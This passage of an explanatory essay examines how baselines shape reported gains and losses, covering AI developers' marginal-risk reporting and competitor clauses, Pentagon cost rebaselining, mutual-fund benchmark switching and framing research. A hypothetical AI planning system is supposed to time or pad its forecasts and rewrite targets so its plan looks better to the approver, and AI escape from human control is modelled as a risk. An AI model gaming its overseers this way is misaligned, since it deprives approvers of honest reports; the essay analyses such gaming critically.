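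A neutral forecaster can also be wrong. Where deforestation has been falling, a ten-year average sets the baseline too high. Swinfield and colleagues add that areas might be more likely to join when people there expect deforestation to drop, which would bias the credits upwards even if every contractor calculated them honestly. In the hospital example, an outside office could set the forecast at 130, but the planning system could wait to propose its plan until it had reason to expect 115.

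Swinfield and colleagues propose dropping forecasts and issuing credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forest over the same period. Developers already wait for measurements of their own forest before they receive credits, so this need not delay payment. But it would make the number of credits harder to predict. West and colleagues also warn that suitable control areas may be hard to find or may run out during a long project. Someone could also damage the control areas to make the project look better.

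## Which comparison AI developers use when they report added risk

Before AI companies release a new model, they assess how it could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Many then report the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds relative to some baseline, as opposed to its absolute risk, which is the total. The company usually chooses the baseline. It also usually decides whether to release the model, under its own safety framework, so the proposer and the approver are often colleagues.

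The marginal risk is R₁ − R₀, where R₁ is the risk with the new model and R₀ is the risk in the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines that developers can use. The review is for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. The table uses invented figures to compare one release with four baselines. In this example, the chance of a certain kind of attack is 1.6% a year with the new model on the market.

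| Best AI available in the baseline | Chance of an attack per year | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.6 points |
| The models of a fixed year, such as 2023 | 1.1% | 0.5 points |
| The company's previous model | 1.4% | 0.2 points |
| A competitor's equally capable model | 1.6% | None |

The chance of an attack after the release is the same in every row, but the developer can report an added risk of anywhere from 0.6 points to zero.

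The table gives the added risk in percentage points because a relative figure can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The case for marginal risk

Absolute risk is very hard to measure because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence for calculating their probability. It is easier to test whether people get further with a task when they have the model than when they have only a search engine. Williams and colleagues criticise one use of marginal risk but think the approach is sensible in general.

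Organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system usually check both against the true outcomes. These may arrive too late, cost too much to find out or never become known, so *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing the new system relative to the old one instead.

Marginal risk also separates a model's effect from dangers that would exist without it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* usually prefers marginal risk where AI worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, such as AI systems that escape human control.

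The strongest practical argument for comparing a model with those already available is that a precaution can hinder legitimate users without reducing risk. Suppose that anyone can download a competitor's model that answers questions about dangerous viruses. If a company's own model is no more capable and refuses the same questions, the refusals hinder legitimate researchers, while an attacker can simply use the other model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It recommends the most intensive checks for releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter checks for releases well below them. But it notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

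Other industries use marginal risk too. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. When a railway replaces its signals, the old ones go out of use, as does the old process in Chen and colleagues' case. But when a developer releases an AI model, its competitors' models stay on the market, so the new model's risk may add to theirs.

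### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies are inconsistent about which type they use.

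They worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If each release raises the existing risk by 5%, the risk after n releases is the original risk multiplied by 1.05ⁿ.

| Releases so far | Increase over the previous release | Increase since before the first release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
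| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |

If the chance of an attack was 1% a year at the start, it is about 1.63% after ten releases. Likewise, if ten software changes in a row each raised missed appointments at the hospital by 5%, the monthly total would go from 100 to 163, although the increase reported in any one proposal would be no more than eight.

Suppose every company follows a rule against releasing a model that raises the risk by more than 10%. All ten releases pass with a post-AI baseline, but the second fails with a pre-AI baseline, because two increases of 5% compound to 10.25%. Five companies that each release two models a year would make all ten releases within a year, and each could truthfully say that its own two had added only about 10%. With a post-AI baseline, a single company could also get around the rule by releasing five models that each raise the risk by 5%. All five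 would pass, though together they would raise the risk about as much as a single model that failed for raising it by 28%.

The 5% is invented, so the calculation is not evidence about real models. A release that is no more capable than its competitors may add much less risk. Defences can also improve, and if they cut the risk by 5% after every release, the total would hardly change. The calculation shows only that a series of small increases can add up to a large one, and that comparing each release with a post-AI baseline would not reveal the total.

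The companies know about the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls it "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The report compares two kinds of standard without choosing between them. A static standard stays at the level of a particular year, such as 2023. It is clear and consistent, but it could hold a careful company back while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and the Forum doubts that companies could keep to it without industry-wide rules. A marginal standard adjusts to what is already possible, but it allows risk creep and lets an irresponsible developer shift the baseline for everyone.

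The Forum also objects that a static standard ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment alone raises the chance of an attack from 1.0% to 1.3%. A comparison with the world of 2023 would attribute the extra 0.3 percentage points to AI. Developers can avoid this by using today's world with only the AI models of 2023 as the baseline, but someone has to estimate the risk in that hypothetical world, and the change of baseline doesn't address the competitive pressure.

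The term "marginal risk" is also used inconsistently. The Forum contrasts marginal standards with static ones, while Alaga and Chen treat both types of baseline as ways to measure marginal risk. A company that reports a "low marginal risk" could therefore mean that its model adds little risk compared with the technology of 2023, or it could be making the much weaker claim that its model adds little compared with what competitors released last month.

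General advice doesn't settle which comparison to use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparison with "appropriate base cases" to tell minimal increases in risk from substantial ones, but people disagree about which base case is appropriate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent and shifting baselines among the field's unsolved problems, since absolute risk could rise unnoticed. It describes risk management as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Readers can't tell from a figure for added risk whether a company has done that unless they also know the baseline level of risk.

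### Six companies that look at their competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company and date of framework | Comparison with other models | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards |
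| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust its own safeguards, under certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities have weaker security | It may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe would not occur without this particular model | Only then does the model reach the "critical" threshold |
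| Microsoft, February 2025 | The model's added help over available tools, including open-weight models | It forms part of the overall assessment |
| Amazon, February 2025 | The model's added help over public research and existing tools, which may include other models | It determines whether the model reaches a threshold |

Microsoft and Amazon compare models to judge how dangerous their own is, but the first three clauses also allowed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to weaken protections on a model they already considered dangerous. Meta's test is so demanding that, read literally, it would exempt two equally dangerous models, because the catastrophe could occur with either one alone. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

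These clauses were fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The first frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no competitor clause.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning. Anthropic argued that if another developer had already passed the threshold without equivalent safeguards, its own addition to the risk would be "small". It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI argued that a competitor's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. It required itself to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also keep its safeguards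 stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

Williams and colleagues suggest another motive, which does not appear in the frameworks. Safeguards take time and money, so a company may not want to maintain them when its competitors don't. That worry is understandable, but it concerns the company's market position and is not evidence that lowering the safeguards is harmless.

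### When a competitor's model makes the added risk small

The companies' argument works best when one dangerous model can replace another. An attacker who already has all the help AI can give gains nothing from a second model with the same abilities. Williams and colleagues point out that the attacker would also have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and have no advantage in using both together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths may be more dangerous in combination.

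The argument is weaker for accidents. Suppose bad health advice seriously harms one in every 100,000 users of a poorly protected chatbot. A competitor's chatbot with 50 million users would then harm 500 people. If a second company with 50 million different users lowered its safeguards to match, it would harm another 500.

The risk of losing control of AI systems may also add up. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so the second model adds almost as much risk as the first. With ten such models, the chance is about 9.6%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

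An honest calculation of marginal risk would include these effects, even with a post-AI baseline. It is a mistake to assume that a competitor's dangerous model makes one's own harmless. If the baseline risk with one model is 1% and the risk with two is 1.99%, the second model adds 0.99 percentage points, which nearly doubles the risk.

Even where the argument holds in principle, a company has to establish that the other model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. If a company can't be sure about its own model, it will probably know less about someone else's. Competitors may exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep some safeguards secret. Either would make a company's case for lowering its own safeguards look stronger than it is. Developers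 have sometimes evaluated each other's models, which should help them make this comparison.

The effect on the whole industry could be worse than any one decision suggests. If every company measures itself against its competitors, the least careful one sets the standard. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the other developer, but it could still lower its protections to just above the lowest level in the industry. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that if companies also include in the baseline the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

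Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. The analogy works for accidents, since one airline's crashes don't make another's less harmful. It fits misuse less well when someone could do the same harm with a competitor's model.

### The frameworks after the review

The second version of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, said that the company's adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.0, from September 2025, dropped that line. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that the new version formally allows the company to justify releasing a model by measuring its added risk against competitors' models.

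Google also changed its test for relaxing security. According to the Frontier Model Forum's report, which came out before version 3.0, Google could adjust security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Under version 3.0, the comparison is with publicly available models that have weaker security, and Google no longer needs any sign that those models are harmless.

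OpenAI appears to have kept its marginal risk clause. The conditions described above are in the "Marginal risk" section of the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, the company published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

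European law may limit what such clauses allow. Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as permitting a company to make comparisons with open models when it decides how to secure its own model against threats such as theft. They think it is less clear whether a company may use these comparisons when it decides on its other safety measures.

Anthropic changed its policy the most. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) began with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The competitor clause was an exception to this commitment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as current.

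Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops both the old clause and the commitment it qualified. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet.

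The new policy describes the old one as promising acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The old policy's competitor clause made it less strict than that. Holden Karnofsky's personal account of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), notes that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

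In return for the looser commitment, Anthropic has to disclose more. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on its models' risks, which must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and still goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is low, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe any benefits of going ahead and what it has done to encourage regulation. When low marginal risk is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

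This improves disclosure, because readers get the level of risk as well as the difference. But Anthropic itself judges whether the industry's risk is high and whether the marginal argument played a major role. It also defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. Its competitors could say the same about Anthropic's models, and each company would then treat the others' risks as unavoidable even though the others could reduce them.

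Anthropic still uses a pre-AI baseline for one of its danger thresholds. A model reaches the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it can replace a scarce specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline can be a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Competitors' newer models therefore shouldn't affect whether Anthropic considers its own model dangerous, but they can affect whether it releases the model anyway.

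GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the rewrite's honesty, arguing that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable safeguards.

Under the current policy, competitors' positions can also raise the standard Anthropic must meet. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own models until it does. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of all competitors, it must make a strong case that it has contained the risk before it proceeds. But Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

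## Prior targets and rewritten baselines

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it also changed the standard outsiders can use to judge its later decisions. Many proposers do something similar when they rebaseline, which means replacing an earlier target or estimate with a new one and measuring deviations from the new one. Rebaselining can be an honest correction, but it can also make a plan that has gone badly appear to be going well.

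### Why a target works as a reference point

People count gains and losses from a target even though it may describe something that has never happened. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as Reference Points*, argue that people show both loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity around goals. In one of their problems, which Collins restates in *Reference dependence*, Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish sets a goal of 39, and both stop, exhausted, after 35.

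Both women did 10 more sit-ups than usual, but Sally is 4 above her goal and Trish is 4 below hers. Tversky and Kahneman's value function assigns 3.4 to Sally's surplus and −7.6 to Trish's shortfall, so Trish should feel her result more strongly. Judging how an imagined person feels is different from approving a plan, but the theory also predicts that people try harder when a goal is close, and a 2024 replication by Au and Feldman found strong support for that prediction. *Goals as Reference Points*, an entry in FORRT's record of replications, lists their replication as successful.

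The hospital plan's 110 missed appointments are a loss of 30 against last year's target of 80. If the hospital had set an easy target of 120 a year ago, 110 would be a gain of 10. If it replaced that target of 80 with 115 today, 110 would be a gain of 5.

An easy target set early makes a plan hard to sell. If patients now miss 100 appointments, a planning system that proposes a target of 120 will probably not win approval. It does better to promise 90 while seeking approval, then replace the 90 with 115 when the results start to come in.

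The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* quotes an Air Force official on how this happens with weapons. Understated costs lead to a small budget, and contractors bid even less than the budget. Five to ten years later, everyone recognises that the real cost is a multiple of the bid. By then the government has spent a lot of money and has a half-finished weapon, so a new estimate is easier to accept than it would have been at the start.

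Rebaselining also makes the next slip feel worse for the proposer. Dai, Milkman and Riis (2015) suggest that a lapse after a fresh start may feel like a large first loss rather than one more small loss added to many. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, slipping from 0 to 10 short of the baseline lowers value by 17.1, compared with 12.9 for slipping from 30 to 40 short. A proposer who has rebaselined therefore has more reason to do so again.

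### Cost limits that moved with the estimate

Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982, after large cost overruns on weapons such as the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. The act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapon rises too far above its estimate. One of the act's two cost measures includes each unit's share of development and construction costs.

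A rise of at least 15% over the current estimate is now a "significant" breach, which the Pentagon must report. A rise of at least 25% is a "critical" breach. Since 2009, a programme in critical breach has had to end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that the new cost estimate is reasonable.

For more than two decades, the law measured cost growth only from a recent estimate, which at first was usually the previous year's report. A programme whose cost rose by 14% every year would never have crossed the 15% limit, although its cost would have more than tripled in ten years. In 1994 Congress replaced the yearly report with a baseline that the Pentagon prepared before each major stage of a programme. But *The Effect of the Nunn–McCurdy Amendment on Unit-Cost-Growth* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers, 2010) explains that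 programmes could still avoid a breach by rebaselining, without having to notify Congress.

Suppose the Pentagon starts developing a helicopter that it expects to cost $100 million per aircraft, leaving inflation aside. Each time the expected cost rises by about 12%, the programme's managers adopt the new figure as the baseline.

| Expected cost per helicopter | Baseline at the time | Growth over current estimate | Growth over original estimate |
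|---|---|---|---|
| $112 million | $100 million | 12% | 12% |
| $125 million | $112 million | 12% | 25% |
| $140 million | $125 million | 12% | 40% |
| $157 million | $140 million | 12% | 57% |

The helicopter ends up costing over half as much again as the managers first said, without a single breach.

Congress dealt with this in the defence act for 2006 by adding limits on growth over the original estimate: 30% for a significant breach and 50% for a critical one. The helicopter now has a significant breach when its cost reaches $140 million and a critical one when it reaches $157 million, however often its managers rebaseline. Congress also hoped for more realistic initial estimates, because an optimistic figure would now count against a programme for years.

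The change had an immediate effect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 17 breaches in the Pentagon's reports for 2005, which came out after the law changed. According to GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), 13 of them exceeded the limits on growth over the original estimate.

### A clean slate for the largest overruns

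Many more programmes would have been in breach if Congress had applied the new limits to their true original estimates. Gansler and colleagues report that 40 of the 85 major programmes had overruns large enough for a breach, and that 25 of those exceeded their original estimates by more than 50%. But the act allowed the Pentagon to reset an original estimate to the current estimate as of 6 January 2006, so the Pentagon did not report those 25 as breaches of the new limit.

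The results were odd. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* notes that the Joint Strike Fighter had exceeded its original estimate by between 30% and 50%, while the F-22A fighter and the Global Hawk drone had exceeded theirs by more than 50%. On this measure, the two programmes with the larger overruns were the ones that escaped a breach. (Global Hawk had a breach anyway, because it was also more than 25% over its current estimate.)

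A reset also left room for further growth. If a weapon's cost had risen from $100 million to $160 million, a reset made $160 million its "original" estimate. The cost could then reach $240 million before it hit the 50% limit, as long as managers rebaselined along the way to stay within the limit on growth over the current estimate.

Legislators may have had a practical reason for the reset. Without it, the Pentagon might have had to reassess and certify some 25 programmes at once. The reset excused the old overruns, but the Pentagon's reports still showed them.

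The rules are now stricter. The Pentagon can revise an original estimate only after a critical breach, and its own policy forbids revising a current estimate to avoid one. Breaches have also become rarer, averaging 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012, compared with about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025).

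The original-estimate rule does not deserve credit for most of that improvement. In its earlier report, the Congressional Research Service mentions tighter budgets, fewer new programmes and better cost estimates as possible causes, and says few analysts attribute the slower cost growth to the act. A more realistic opening estimate also reduces the number of breaches without making any weapon cheaper.

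### Sentinel's next baseline

The largest current test of these rules is Sentinel, the missile that will replace the US Air Force's Minuteman III. In early 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach. That July the Pentagon certified the programme and put the cost of a modified version at about $140.9 billion. Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050* says this was about 81% above the September 2020 baseline, which implies a baseline of about $78 billion.

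The Pentagon also withdrew its 2020 approval for Sentinel to enter full development. Military Times (2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled the baselines attached to that approval, and that the first flight has slipped by about four years, to March 2028. The programme therefore needs a new approval and a new baseline.

Both have taken most of 2026. In February, officials said new cost estimates would not arrive until the end of the year (Defense One, *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end*, 2026). Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the figures were still not ready in September. On 5 December, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that the new approval was close.

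Because Sentinel has had a critical breach, the Pentagon may replace even its original estimate. If the new baseline is $141 billion and the number of missiles stays the same, the programme could grow to about $162 billion, more than twice the 2020 figure, before even a significant breach. Until then, officials could truthfully report that growth since the last approval was within limits. The next critical breach would come at about $176 billion.

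The Air Force does have a reason for a new baseline, because its plans have changed. It had hoped to reuse much of Minuteman's infrastructure, but found that a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to dig new silos instead. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that the Air Force plans 450, one for each existing silo, and that up to 120 could be on land it doesn't yet own.

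But new silos are only partly a change of scope. The Air Force always needed working silos and underestimated what they would require, so much of the extra cost reflects a mistake in the first estimate. The $140.9 billion estimate also predates the decision to dig all 450 silos, which officials made to try to control costs, so the next estimate could be higher or lower.

The next estimate could also prove too low. In 2026 GAO still listed an integrated master schedule and a final launch facility design among the things the Air Force could fix during the restructuring. A baseline that the Pentagon sets before those are finished is more likely to need replacing.

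The 81% figure is public because the law required the Pentagon to announce the breach, analyse its causes and defend the programme's continuation. Later reports can still mislead readers who have forgotten the old baseline, because they give growth since the new one.

### Funds that change their own history

American rules require a mutual fund to show its past returns next to those of at least one broad market index, so investors can see whether its managers beat the market. But under the rules Mullally and Rossi (2025) studied in *Moving the Goalposts*, a fund could change its index freely and then compare its past returns with the new one. It had to disclose the old index for only one year after the change.

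Suppose a fund has returned 40% over five years while its benchmark index has returned 45%, leaving the fund 5 points behind. The fund then switches to an index that returned 38% over the same five years, and its brochure shows it 2 points ahead, although its investors have made no more money than before.

Rebaselining a weapons programme changes the point from which future overruns are counted, but the fund has changed its record for past years. A manager who sets a new target for next year may still miss it, whereas a fund can look up how every index has performed and choose one it has already beaten.

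The hospital could do the same by changing last year's target from 80 missed appointments to 105, then reporting that last year's total of 100 was 5 better than the target.

In *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, a summary of their research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Mullally and Rossi report that 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed their benchmarks at least once between 2006 and 2018. These funds made an average of 2.27 changes. The indexes they added had lower past returns than the ones they already used, by 0.83 percent over one year, 2.39 percent over five years and 4.81 percent over ten.

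These figures come from the working paper. The abstract of the version published in 2025 omits the counts but also reports that funds added indexes with lower past returns and dropped indexes with higher ones.

A fund may switch indexes because its investment strategy has changed, so no single switch proves an intention to mislead. But changes in strategy wouldn't explain why the new index had so often performed poorly. If they explained most of the switches, the new indexes should resemble the funds' actual strategies. Yet when Mullally and Rossi compared the added indexes with the ones that best matched each fund's strategy, the gap in past returns was even larger. Funds with high fees, poor results or sales through brokers were also more likely to switch.

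Over the five years after a change, funds that had changed benchmarks attracted $70 million more than funds that hadn't. This doesn't prove that the new benchmark attracted the money, because a fund that changes its benchmark may also change its advertising or pay brokers more. Better management is an unlikely explanation, though, since these funds continued to underperform their peers, according to the published abstract.

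Mullally and Rossi propose that regulators consider requiring funds to compare their past returns only with the benchmarks they cited at the time. The fund in the example could adopt its new index, but only for the years after the switch. Its record for the first five years would still show 40% against 45%.

This would remove the benefit of hindsight while leaving funds free to change their strategies. A fund could still choose an index it expects to be easy to beat, but it would risk being wrong.

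### When a new baseline is justified

Keeping an obsolete target can do harm. If people try harder when a goal is close, hospital staff who have no hope of cutting missed appointments to 80 may put in less effort than they would with a realistic target. A target far out of reach also tempts a manager to gamble on the ambitious version of the plan. So an approver shouldn't treat every request for a new baseline as an attempt to hide something.

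A change of scope is the easiest reason to check because it should account for a specific amount. Suppose the target of 80 missed appointments assumed 1,000 bookings a month, and a new clinic has since raised bookings to 1,250. A target of 100 would keep the rate at 8%. If the planning system proposes 115 instead, the clinic accounts for 20 of the 35 extra missed appointments, and the other 15 are unexplained. The plan's 110 would be 5 below the proposed target but 10 above the one adjusted for the clinic.

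Congress wrote a similar test into the Nunn-McCurdy rules for programmes that change the number of weapons they buy. The Pentagon cut a planned order for one type of small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 after deciding that it needed fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but fixed costs such as development were spread over fewer bombs. The official cost per bomb therefore rose by 17%, which counted as a significant breach.

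A programme with a critical breach of this kind can now keep its approval if, without the change in quantity, its unit cost would have risen by no more than 5% over the current estimate and no more than 10% over the original. The change in quantity also must not be a response to rising costs, delays or technical problems.

The condition about motive matters because a programme can cut its order for other reasons. According to a press report that the Congressional Research Service cites, the Marine Corps reduced a planned purchase of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and the programme's manager said this was to avoid a critical breach, which would have had to be reported to Congress. The bomb programme also cut its order by almost half, but it did so because it needed fewer bombs, and the cut caused a breach.

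Timing is another clue. If the hospital changes its target when the clinic opens, nobody yet knows whether the change will make the plan look better. If it waits for the monthly figures, it can choose a target it has already met. A late change can still be made honestly, for example when a recession turns out far deeper than forecast. But a proposer who changes the baseline after seeing the results should have to give stronger reasons, and preferably have someone else approve the new figure.

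An approver who has seen several revisions can also check their direction. A hospital that raises its target when a clinic opens should lower it if the clinic closes. If bookings have gone both up and down while the target has only become easier to meet, changes in scope can't fully explain the revisions.

The simplest way to check a revised target is to see whether the proposer still reports the original. An honest proposer loses little by writing "110 missed appointments, against a revised target of 100 and an original target of 80", and adding that the new clinic accounts for the difference between the targets. A proposer who is using the new target to hide a failure has to leave out the old one, because printing both would expose the failure.

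## Is any baseline the correct one?

An approver who has both the original target and the revised one can see what happened, but she may still wonder which of them shows how well the plan has done. A sceptic would answer that neither does, and could argue as follows:

1. An outcome is a gain or a loss only relative to a baseline.
2. For most plans, several baselines are reasonable.
3. Nothing neutral selects one of them.
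4. Therefore no description of a plan as a gain or a loss is the correct one.

Comparisons that name their baseline can still be true if the argument is correct. The hospital's plan is both "20 fewer than forecast" and "10 more than now". The argument challenges the claim that the plan is an improvement, or makes things worse, without reference to any baseline. If it is correct, a proposer who picks the most flattering baseline has only chosen among equally good descriptions, and the approver has no clear grounds for complaint.

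### Schelling's tax on the childless

The first premise is close to a definition, but it matters only if people need to talk about gains and losses. The planning system could instead give levels, such as 110 missed appointments with the plan and 130 without it. A manager who cares only about the number of missed appointments can choose the lower level without picking a baseline.

Levels are less helpful when the question is about fairness. *Framing and Taxation* (McCaffery and Baron, 2003) recounts a classroom demonstration by the economist Thomas Schelling that shows why. His students objected to a tax policy that would give rich parents a larger deduction for a child than poor parents. Schelling then pointed out that a deduction for having a child treats the childless household as the normal case. If a household with children is the normal case, the childless pay a surcharge instead. The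 students also objected to making poor childless couples pay as large a surcharge as rich ones.

These answers contradict each other, as some of the tax bills from McCaffery and Baron's own experiment show.

| Couple's income | Tax with two children | Tax without children |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $33,000 |

This system can be described as a bonus for parents that gives the poorer couple $1,000 and the richer couple $3,000, which seems unfair to the poor. It can also be described as a surcharge of the same amounts on the childless, which seems fair. Let p be the difference between the poorer couple's two tax bills and r the difference between the richer couple's. Anyone who objects to giving the rich a larger bonus wants r to be no greater than p. Anyone who objects to charging the poor as large a surcharge as the rich wants r to be greater than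 p, so no tax system can satisfy both objections.

McCaffery and Baron put such figures to 49 people online, each of whom judged the same final tax bills under both descriptions. On average, they thought the bonuses gave too much to the rich and the surcharges took too much from the poor, and they thought bonuses were fairer overall. But for one-earner couples with or without children, only 19 participants showed the full reversal, one showed the opposite, and most showed neither.

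The other evidence is mixed. McCaffery and Baron note that an earlier study of 219 employees of German firms also found a preference for bonuses but rejected Schelling's hypothesis. But Kuehnhanss and Heyndels (2018), in *All's fair in taxation*, found the reversal among 608 local politicians in Flanders. The politicians gave poorer families the larger reward for having children when the policy was a benefit, and richer families the larger reward when it was a tax. The effect varied with the ideology of the politician's party. Local politicians help set real taxes and benefits, and Kuehnhanss and Heyndels worry that they could design lopsided ones while trying to be fair.

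A defender of level descriptions can reply that the reversal is a mistake and that the table corrects it. With all four tax bills in view, a voter can ask what each household has left and what it needs, without deciding whether it is normal to have children. This is a good reply for anyone who thinks fairness depends only on where people end up. But many people also care whether the state is rewarding or punishing someone, and they can't determine that from the four tax bills.

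### When people prefer the penalty

In *When Do People Prefer Carrots to Sticks?*, Evers, Inbar and colleagues (2016) found that people don't always prefer a policy described as a reward, as they would if they simply disliked losses. In one of the 13 studies, Dutch students rated a plan to give organ donors priority if they ever needed an organ themselves. Some read that donors would move up the waiting list by a month, and others that non-donors would move down by a month. The order of the list is the same either way. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students gave the first description 1.09 and the second −1.93.

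The preference reversed when the policy concerned a duty. Another group read about drivers who park illegally in spaces reserved for disabled people. Moving offenders down the waiting list for a parking permit scored 1.18, while moving everyone else up scored −0.14. People seem to want rewards for optional good deeds and punishments for failing to do what is required.

Evers and colleagues tried several ways to eliminate this effect. They asked some people to write down what the organ policy would mean for donors and for non-donors, and showed others both descriptions side by side. The preference persisted, and it was just as strong side by side (1.08 against −3.24). It also persisted when they told participants that the policy makers had chosen the description by coin toss, so that participants couldn't infer from the wording what the policy makers thought of non-donors. It disappeared only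 when the researchers attached the opposite purpose to each description, for instance by saying that donors would move up to punish non-donors.

The same could happen at the hospital. Suppose it gives priority to patients who keep their appointments over those who miss them. If patients see keeping appointments as a duty, they should prefer to hear that people who miss them will move down the list, but if they see it as a courtesy, they should prefer to hear that reliable patients will move up.

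Whether any of this is irrational depends on what counts as the same option. Kahneman and Tversky held that if people recognise two versions of a choice as equivalent when they see them together, they should prefer the same option when they see each version separately. But someone who thinks punishing and rewarding are different acts won't accept the two organ policies as equivalent, even if every patient ends up in the same place on the list. Grüne-Yanoff finds no generally accepted test of which differences between descriptions are relevant. He quotes the economist Michael Bacharach, who argued that one must first settle "what it is rational to care about".

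So people use the conduct they think others owe as their baseline. This counts against the idea that baselines are arbitrary, but it doesn't refute the third premise, because a view about what people owe each other isn't neutral.

The second premise is also too broad, since a padded forecast is never a reasonable baseline. But the sceptic needs only two reasonable baselines that give different results, such as the present figure of 100 and the forecast of 130.

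### The best available alternative

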